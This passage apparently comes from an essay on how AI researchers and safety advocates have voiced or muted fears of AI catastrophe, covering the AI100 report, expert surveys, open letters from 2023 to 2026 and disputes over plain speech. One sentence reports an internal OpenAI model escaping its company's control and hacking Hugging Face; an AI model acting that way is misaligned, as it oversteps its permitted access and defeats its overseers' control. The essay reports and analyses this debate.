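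The letter was milder than what Russell and Tegmark believed, but their article was public, and the research agenda that accompanied the letter discussed superintelligent machines that people might be unable to control. Researchers who disagreed about extinction could also sign a mild letter together. Selman noted in his slides that the field had no consensus on what to do about human-level AI, even though more researchers now thought it was approaching. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder because self-driving cars needed it too. He thought building safeguards into AI systems was more promising.

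The letter's mild wording did less to calm the press. Max Tegmark recalled a headline, beside a picture of a Terminator, about Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking signing a letter to prevent a robot uprising.

### The reassurance of 2016 and the principles of 2017

Horvitz also founded the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. In his memo *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the project's origins to the AAAI panel and included loss of control among the subjects that the project should study.

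The first AI100 report appeared in September 2016. Five of its 17 authors, including the chairman, Peter Stone, had served on the 2009 panel. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". In the same report, they worried about a backlash, warning that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, it might slow the technology or drive it underground, which would hamper work on making it safe.

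Since the report looked ahead only to 2030, the word "imminent" was defensible. But the report also said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Few other AI researchers seem to have believed that such machines were probably impossible. In a survey the same year, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061.

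In January 2017 Tegmark's institute held another conference, at Asilomar, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. At least 90 per cent of the participants had supported each one. The principles were more direct than the 2015 letter. One was that people should plan for risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Another was that, without a consensus, researchers should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. The AI100 report had made such an assumption four months earlier.

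The organisers' views were publicly known by then. At the same conference, Tegmark asked a panel on camera whether superintelligence was possible. The panelists included Russell, Selman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, and apart from a joke by Musk they all said yes. What the organisers asked others to endorse was closer to what they believed than it had been in 2015, though the principles still included no probability of disaster or call for slower progress.

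### Russell's accusation and the sceptics' reply

Russell attacked the AI100 report in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He thought his colleagues were treating warnings about AI as attacks on it, and defending their field by denying that it could succeed. He likened them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff at full speed and tells the passengers not to worry because the bus will run out of petrol first.

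Stuart Russell pointed out that experts can be badly wrong when they say something will never happen. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When colleagues wanted to keep quiet about AI's risks to protect funding, Russell answered that unsafe AI would bring no benefits, and that the nuclear industry had suffered far more from its accidents than it would have from taking the danger seriously.

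Russell's account of his colleagues' motives is plausible but hard to prove. The AI100 report's warning about fear and suspicion shows that they had the public's reaction in mind, but not that they doubted what they wrote. Russell produced no private remarks in which they admitted to believing something else.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, examined the same suspicion more cautiously in 2018. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. Companies might use it to avoid regulation, as tobacco firms did when they cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Academics might use it to protect the reputation and funding of AI as a whole, much as nanotechnologists had distanced themselves from Drexler's molecular machines.

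Baum found only hints of either. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and most of the debate was civil. Only two of the 45 projects then trying to build general AI dismissed the risks. He thought researchers had less need to defend their field during a boom, but that this could change if another AI winter came or if regulation threatened large profits. He also recognised that one statement can have both kinds of motive, which makes his distinction hard to apply to individuals.

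The sceptics said they simply thought the danger was remote. Ng said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He and others thought the subject distracted people from nearer problems such as lost jobs. Etzioni objected that doomsday predictions ignored the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent.

Etzioni supported his case with a 2016 survey that asked AAAI's fellows, some of the most distinguished people in the field, when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. He added the two groups together and reported that 92.5 per cent considered it beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.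 Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2045 would have counted as one of Etzioni's sceptics. Etzioni later apologised for including in his article a quotation that compared the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned about superintelligence, to Donald Trump.

### Lessons from Asilomar and nanotechnology

The people most worried about AI also studied earlier technologies. In 2015, Katja Grace was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *The Asilomar Conference*, published that year, she asked whether the biologists of 1975 had faced a similar problem. Critics doubted that anyone could usefully prepare for a new and complicated danger many years in advance, with little feedback and few eminent scientists on their side. Grace wanted to know whether anyone had done so.

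Grace found that the arguments about recombinant DNA were about as speculative as those about AI. But the outcomes people feared from AI, such as universal unemployment or government by machines, were stranger. The biologists also had much better support from their own profession. Leading molecular biologists signed the moratorium letter, whereas AI researchers were "rarely the people leading action on AI risk".

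In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser drew a related lesson for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy from several small fields' attempts to grow. Early advocates of two of these fields, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them), had sought publicity before they had persuaded scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists became hostile, which probably held both fields back.

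Two failed fields are weak evidence that people worried about AI should win over researchers first and stay out of the newspapers. Chemists also had technical reasons to doubt Drexler, and they might have rejected his machines even if he had never written a popular book. Still, this strategy was the obvious lesson to draw, and the Puerto Rico organisers had already done something similar.

Courting AI researchers also discouraged proposals that they would hate. In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace observed that people who thought AI might kill everyone had spent well over a decade trying to design a safe version, but had hardly discussed slowing the dangerous one. Many thought that coordinating so many companies and countries was hopeless. Others feared turning AI researchers against safety work or looking like Luddites. She replied that societies often hold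 back valuable technologies, citing nuclear power and genetically modified food among other examples.

Some of the people she was criticising had judged a slowdown impossible, which was a reasonable view. But if others avoided the subject to keep AI researchers friendly, then safety advocates had also been limiting what they discussed, for fear of a backlash from those researchers rather than from the public.

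### What researchers said anonymously

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, because some people treated the subject as science fiction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at about one in three. But two of the groups had attended conferences on general AI or its philosophy, so they were not typical of the field.

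Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has since surveyed a broader population. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, it contacted people who had recently published at two major machine learning conferences and repeated nearly all the questions from a 2016 survey. There were 738 respondents, about 17 per cent of those invited. According to the group's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Forty-eight per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 25 per cent gave zero.

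A larger survey followed in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the two surveys. Each respondent answered the general question about long-run effects and one of the more specific questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

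| Question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect extremely bad | 5% (559 answers) | 5% (2,704 answers) | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar | 5% (149 answers) | 5% (1,321 answers) | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% (162 answers) | 10% (661 answers) | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (655 answers) | 41% |

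The 10 per cent and 5 per cent figures cannot both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, which could explain the gap in 2022, but a gap appeared again in the much larger sample of 2023. Respondents probably found extinction easier to imagine when the question described how it might happen. People who rarely work with probabilities may also write 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported similar complaints about the survey after newspapers repeated the 5 per cent figure in January 2024.

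The low response rate is another weakness. In 2023, 15 per cent of those invited took part, and 58 per cent of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. If everyone who did not take part would have given a lower figure, the share among all those invited would be only about 9 per cent.

There are good reasons to think it is much higher than that. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Worried people would therefore have had little more reason than others to take part, and few respondents left on seeing the extinction questions. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

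Other surveys suggest that 5 per cent may be somewhat high but not absurd. Grace and colleagues cite one from 2019 in which machine learning researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2 per cent. In another, from 2022, 36 per cent of computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though only about 5 per cent of the linguists contacted replied.

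Researchers at University College London criticised AI Impacts for asking scientists to make predictions at all. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues instead asked people what one thing about AI worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1 per cent) or the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4 per cent). Malicious use came top with 10.6 per cent. They analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4 per cent of the people they had contacted. They give the response rate as 7.6 per cent because they count everyone who started the survey.

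The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. O'Donovan and colleagues show that existential risk was not most researchers' main concern, but did not ask how likely they thought it was.

More recent studies suggest growing concern about the scenario that the AAAI panel had doubted. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, although academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported on a survey in which more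 than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, only 35 per cent had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, but that survey asked a different question of a different sample.

The median probability that survey respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent both in 2016, when the AI100 report was reassuring the public, and in 2023, after a year of public warnings. But the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023.

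A 5 per cent risk arguably fits the phrase "low likelihood", which the panel had used in 2009. But the panel had also proposed to share a sense of comfort with the public, and few people would feel comfortable boarding an aircraft with a one in twenty chance of crashing. Many researchers apparently saw no conflict between that level of risk and reassuring the public. In 2023, 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

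## The open letters on AI since 2023

Two open letters had made the dangers of AI front-page news by the time of AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, and three more large ones have followed. Open letters name their signatories but usually don't give probabilities, whereas the survey collected probabilities from people it did not name.

### What the letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute had left extinction out of its 2015 letter, but it was much blunter in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Fortune (2023) reported that the institute also asked for liability rules, more public money for safety research and new regulators. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread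 propaganda, take over all the jobs and perhaps eventually replace humanity, but it gave no probability for any of this. Its precedents for holding back a technology were human cloning and gain-of-function research, the kind of virus experiment for which the White House had halted new funding in 2014.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk*. The statement doesn't estimate the risk, explain how AI might kill everyone or propose a policy, so a company could endorse it without changing anything it did.

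In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Over 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the sentence about extinction, did not. The institute's introduction listed dangers, beginning with people losing their economic usefulness and ending with extinction, but the statement itself named no particular danger and left open how governments would enforce a ban.

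Employees of the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter dated 28 July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 employee signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems". They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the most advanced work. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signers did not ask for a slowdown now or say what would justify one, and their employers made no promises.

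CAIS organised the most recent of the five, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It notes that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that "could concentrate power and escape human control", and accuses the company of racing to build that AI first. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its attempt to amass power. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories six days later. The statement proposes no rule or law and condemns only Anthropic, although its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. The organisers' reason for singling it out was that Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company.

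### Wording that suits people who disagree

Someone who puts the chance of AI causing extinction at 1 per cent can sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023, and so can someone who puts it at 90 per cent, because both think the risk deserves attention. According to a news report carried by techyes, the organisers trimmed the statement to make it as widely acceptable as possible. Any further clause, such as a date, a cause or a remedy, would have given someone a reason not to sign.

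The later letters were longer, but their wording left similar room for disagreement.

| Wording | A very worried signer can mean | A less worried signer can mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Risk of extinction" (May 2023) | Extinction is likely unless we act | Even a small chance deserves some work |
| A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support (October 2025) | A ban that may never end | A delay while safety research catches up |
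| Society "may need the option to buy time" (July 2026) | We will die if we do not slow down | We should have brakes, even if we never use them |
| "Anthropic warns that" AI could escape control (November 2026) | The warning is true, so the company is reckless | The warning is marketing, so the company is dishonest |

Mowshowitz collected public comments in which signers of the July letter explained why they signed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised accelerationist followers, who want people to build AI as fast as possible, to fight any permanent pause.

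Mowshowitz thinks the drafters achieved this by asking for preparation instead of action, writing "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and not spelling out the worst dangers. He supports the letter but did not organise it, so this is an informed reader's interpretation. Altman gave more direct evidence when he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI, which would have to obey any future limit, therefore had a say in how its own employees asked for one.

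The November statement brought together people whose views were even further apart. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears that AI will cause human extinction, signed it along with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks extinction very likely. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and several leaders of groups that campaign to pause AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). They could agree on this text because it attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so nobody who signed had to say whether the warning was correct.

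### Why people signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, when over 50,000 people had signed the pause letter, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), checked whether signatories believed what it said. For *Why They're Worried*, they emailed 143 early signatories, made up of the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory at MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and the students spoke to 21 of them. The group included retired professors, active researchers, lawyers and company heads from five continents.

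Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Some did not want one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

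Only a few shared the letter's focus on threats to human existence. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said, and he wanted people to address present dangers. He expected phishing emails to become more convincing and office jobs to be lost. Others mentioned fake kidnapping calls made with cloned voices, users' emotional attachment to chatbots, automated weapons, and the treatment of Kenyan workers who screen violent material for technology companies.

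Signatories of the moratorium letter mainly wanted to draw attention to the issue. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious when none of them could safely slow down alone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, had governments in mind and said that change would come from regulators, not from a thousand signatures. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models more reliable, would be content if the moratorium failed but the public noticed the risks. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but "you weigh it up," and on average it matched what he believed.

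The sample is small, and three-quarters of those contacted did not contribute. The interviews also took place after weeks of public criticism, so some signatories may have been distancing themselves from an embarrassing text. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course and let the interviewees approve how it represented them. This protected against misquotation, but it also means that most of the views in the paper are ones people were willing to publish. The study shows that some well-informed people signed a letter they largely rejected and readily said so, but it can't show what share of the 50,000 signatories believed in the danger.

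Vardi's signature suggested more alarm about extinction than he felt, and none of this is muting in the sense of hiding a fear. Several signatories still disagreed with the text a month after endorsing it, so there is also no sign that their views drifted toward it.

### What a signature shows

Suppose an organiser approaches 100 researchers, of whom 20 seriously fear an AI catastrophe. A broadly worded letter might attract 18 of the worried researchers and 32 of the others, so only 36 per cent of its 50 signers would hold the fear that newspapers attributed to them. A letter that required signers to state that they expected a catastrophe might attract 16 of the worried researchers and two of the others. Nearly nine in ten of those signers would seriously fear a catastrophe, but 18 names would make a weaker headline. An organiser who wants many names therefore has to accept that each signature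 is weaker evidence of the signer's fear.

The signers of the five letters also gave up little, whereas Berg and others had given up their own experiments under the moratorium of 1974. Few signers of the pause letter were training models larger than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI.

Signing might carry great risk for an employee or none, depending on their employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In a rough count quoted by Mowshowitz, Andrew Trask compared the early signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn and found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's employees may have been more worried, or they may have found it easier to sign something their chief executive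 had signed. The 96 per cent of staff across the three companies who had not signed had not necessarily rejected the letter, since the count was made on its first day and the staff totals included people with no part in research. Even with the companies' approval, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names from the public list.

Letters are still useful because they name people who share a concern, which anonymous surveys cannot do. CAIS wrote in the introduction to its 2023 statement that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge means that people know something and also know that everyone else knows it. Kuran and Sunstein argue that people who hide an opinion become less aware of others who share it. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 had already shown that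 many researchers saw some chance of extinction, but not which ones. The CAIS statement listed names under one sentence about extinction, so a nervous researcher could see which of her colleagues had signed. The pause letter was less useful to her because its signers might have been worried about other risks, such as phishing.

### Do such warnings distract from present harms?

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan attacked the pause letter within days, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). The letter warned of deliberate propaganda, machines taking every job and the loss of control of civilisation. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that it neglected a nearer danger in each case: people were already relying on chatbots that got facts wrong, companies were already using AI to exploit workers and concentrate power, and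 chatbots connected to other software could already leak personal data. They also thought that the letter exaggerated what AI could do, which would help the companies sell it.

Other critics have made the same complaint about company policies. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in 2026 that Anthropic had always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harms from existing products, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

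The organisers had also considered present harms. The pause letter asked for liability rules, which would cover a faulty chatbot as well as a rogue superintelligence. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks that people also had to deal with. But the interviews support the critics in one respect, because many of the people who lent the pause letter their authority were thinking about fraud, jobs and working conditions. Struckman and Kupiec note that the public heard almost only from a few famous signatories, such as Musk and Max Tegmark.

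The charge of exaggeration has become less convincing. The pause letter concerned systems more powerful than GPT-4, and such systems now do things that would have sounded like science fiction in 2023. Shortly before the July 2026 letter, an internal OpenAI model escaped the company's control and hacked another company, Hugging Face. That incident makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a fantasy that only helps sales, though it does not show that extinction is likely.

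Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present problems such as bias, and others about benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about different risks.

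Participants who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The lack of a drop in that concern is informative because the sample was large. If the researchers had pooled the participants and split them evenly among the three kinds of headline, they could usually have detected a fall from 70 to 67 per cent in the share worried about a given harm, though they might have missed a smaller one.

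This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which readers have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about robots leaves less for other problems. Other versions remain untested. A person answering a survey can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a charity has limited money. If the letters distract anyone, it is most likely legislators, editors and funders, and the experiments did not study people in those roles. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas newspapers covered the 2023 letters for months, and a headline carries less authority than hundreds of eminent signatories. The experiments did not test whether warnings make people overrate what AI products can do.

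### Too loud or too quiet?

Organisers have reason to make a letter alarming, because reporters ignore mild ones, but also to tone it down, because cautious people refuse to sign alarming ones. The same text can overstate one signer's fears and understate another's. The pause letter, for example, was too alarming for Vardi but too mild for James Koppel, a software researcher. Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody could safely develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. He considered even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity too high, and a six-month pause would have done little to address that risk.

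The length of an open letter seems to affect what it can include. A long letter can contain some lines that many signers reject, because people can do as Rosman did and judge it as a whole. The pause letter included such lines for emphasis. The organisers of a one-sentence statement have to find a claim that every signer can accept. The extinction statement was the least that its most worried signers could have said, though it sounded extreme. It was not extreme by the standards of the field, since governments spend heavily on dangers much less likely than the typical estimate in the AI Impacts surveys.

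The need for particular signers also affects a letter's wording. The July 2026 letter would have carried little weight without senior people at the companies, and it is the most clearly muted of the five. Soares went through it line by line and called it "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that AI could make the future much better but that this "outcome is not guaranteed". He pointed out that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing would not begin a joint statement by praising the commute. He wanted the signers to say that society might need the option to stop before automated research ran out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

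If he is right, the drafters muted the letter for fear of a backlash, though not mainly from the public. They needed the approval of employers, of colleagues who disliked any talk of stopping, and of an American government that had to agree to the request. Mowshowitz reads the phrase about "building on work already underway" as a pitch to the White House. The compromise was probably worthwhile for a letter meant to start government work, since a franker text with fifty signatures would have been easier to ignore. But an official who reads only the text will learn that unnamed "emerging risks" may need attention, not that some signers fear for human survival. The signers could add a comment in their own words, but only 70 of the first 1,134 did.

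## The dispute among AI safety advocates over saying what they believe

Soares's objection to the mild wording of the July 2026 letter is part of an argument AI safety advocates have had among themselves for over a decade. Most people on both sides think AI could kill everyone. They disagree about whether to tell politicians and the public this plainly, or to talk about milder dangers and modest laws that seem easier to accept.

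### The case for restraint

An early version of the case for holding back some unusual views came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Wildeford (2014) argued in *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* that people take weird opinions less seriously, and that one odd belief makes a person's other beliefs look odd too. Someone who urges friends to give half their income to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), become vegan, sign up for cryonics and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed by pushing just one.

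Wildeford therefore advised readers to choose their unusual causes carefully and otherwise to back "normal" policies that are almost as good. A supporter of universal basic income, for example, could campaign for better tax credits. He suggested that the effective altruism movement might leave AI risk to MIRI and say little about it on its careers website. In the forum discussion *How nervous should we be about talking about/recommending action on AI risk?*, an admirer of MIRI likewise advised leaving it out when first introducing newcomers to the movement, because they already had to accept that giving to Cancer Research UK was a poor choice.

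Wildeford admitted that his evidence was not strong, and the weakest part of his argument is the idea of a "set amount" of credibility. A claim sounds less strange once respected people have made it, so a speaker who loses some credibility by making it can reduce the loss for the next person who repeats it. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction were counting on this effect.

By then the argument was about responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those improved. METR, the research group that proposed the idea, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

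Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy had spent months helping to get companies to adopt these policies. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's, at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built very advanced AI soon. "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now," he wrote. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

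Karnofsky was unsure about campaigning for a pause because he thought governments might impose only a partial one. They might ban large training runs but still allow companies to improve algorithms and produce more chips. When the ban ended, companies could use those algorithms and chips all at once, and people might feel that the campaigners had "cried wolf". AI could then advance faster than if nobody had paused, in a fiercer international race. No government has tried such a pause, so this prediction is untested.

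He also wanted a broad coalition. Some people find catastrophic risks ridiculous, some expect companies to solve the problems in time, and others care more about keeping the United States ahead of its rivals. Few of them would support an immediate pause, but all might agree that a company should stop if its AI became dangerous in some specified way. Once governments accepted that one condition could justify a pause, they could add others.

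Making a modest proposal works as a strategy only if listeners do not assume it is everything its supporters want. Karnofsky, for example, worried that people would take his not campaigning for a pause as opposition to one.

### Leahy and Alfour's accusation

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour ran Conjecture, an AI company in London. In October 2023 Leahy and Alfour published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, which attacked people who kept quiet about wanting AI development to stop. Their main argument has five premises:

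1. In a saner world, all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, would already have stopped. If it continues, there is more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.
2. Many people in AI safety believe this.
3. In public they do not say so, and they promote responsible scaling policies much more loudly.
4. Politicians and investors therefore conclude that most safety experts see an acceptable way to continue.
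5. Hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the motive.

Leahy and Alfour argued that many people in AI safety were lying and that this was a terrible strategy, because each silent expert made those who spoke up look more extreme. Many of the people they criticised said they were constrained by the Overton window, the range of policies the public will take seriously. Leahy and Alfour answered, "YOU ARE the Overton window."

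Leahy and Alfour accused Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop responsible scaling policies, of "the loudest silence". They said that anyone who agreed with them could disprove the accusation by saying so publicly. Christiano and Karnofsky both published their views that month. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. Both men therefore held something like the belief Leahy and Alfour attributed to them, but were willing to state it.

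Christiano also disagreed with the first premise. He thought the current risk was low enough for a company with a good plan to continue, and that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold. He granted that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it still caused a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and he doubted the name was right.

Several commenters objected that Leahy and Alfour had misstated the beliefs of the people they accused. Some expected good regulation to bring the risk below 10 per cent without a pause, and others thought a badly designed pause would make things worse. People with those views were not hiding a belief that everything should stop at once.

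Other replies concerned the fifth premise. One commenter said most people would call such silence misleading, or at most a lie by omission, and objected that the authors had used a loaded word to win the argument. Supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest either. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they do not misrepresent what they want.

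### When silence becomes deception

In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, Alfour described a critic who argued that leaving something out cannot be lying, because witnesses in court must separately promise to tell "the whole truth". The critic may be right about the word "lying", but courts ask for both promises because a witness can mislead a jury by omitting facts as well as by stating false ones.

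A campaigner who would prefer a $20 minimum wage can honestly argue for $15 if she admits her preference when asked, but she is dishonest if she denies it. Leahy and Alfour gave little evidence that safety advocates had denied their views in this way. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Habryka and Jimenez, 2023) provides better evidence. It is a published conversation between two insiders who disliked the word "lying" but shared some of the concern.

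Oliver Habryka said that for about five years, people working on AI policy had usually been the loudest in urging others not to discuss existential risk publicly. They feared the whole field would look like clowns. Olivia Jimenez, who had moved to Washington, said a few policy people elsewhere had told her they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same. They were asking her to mislead people who asked her directly, which goes further than choosing what to emphasize.

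Habryka also criticised Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. A senator had asked Matheny about apocalyptic risks from AI, ending with how soon such problems might arise, and Matheny answered, "I don't know." He could honestly have been unsure about the timing.

Jimenez was more troubled by tone. She thought typical statements about balancing innovation and safety were not lies, but did not sound "like someone who thinks we all might die". An official could hear many of these accurate statements without learning how frightened the speakers were.

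Habryka and Jimenez were recalling private conversations and did not say how common such requests were. Their account is good evidence that advocates muted their views and sometimes concealed them, but not that most advocates lied. Habryka also feared that secrecy would cause its own backlash if officials discovered that a close-knit group had quietly gained influence in government. Twenty years earlier, Drexler had made a similar prediction about Smalley's reassurances.

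### Soares's case for plain speech

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) accused his colleagues of cowardice but not of lying. He argued mainly that their caution did not work. People who fear superintelligence often talk to politicians about terrorists making bioweapons with AI instead, because they expect it to sound more reasonable. Soares thought the bioweapons argument was often no easier to accept and took time away from their real concern. Such caution could also make listeners suspicious, since few people who expected AI to kill everyone would respond by asking companies for annual reports.

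He suggested that experienced people got this wrong because they mistook their own discomfort for a forecast of how others would react. If they then raised the risk of extinction in an embarrassed tone, listeners took the cue and dismissed it, which seemed to confirm the forecast. He used "courage" to mean naming the problem plainly, which he thought people could do politely. One commenter who disagreed with him about the level of risk still supported this advice, saying people should work out what they do firmly believe and say it without shame.

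Soares described a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to say what they thought, but the boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

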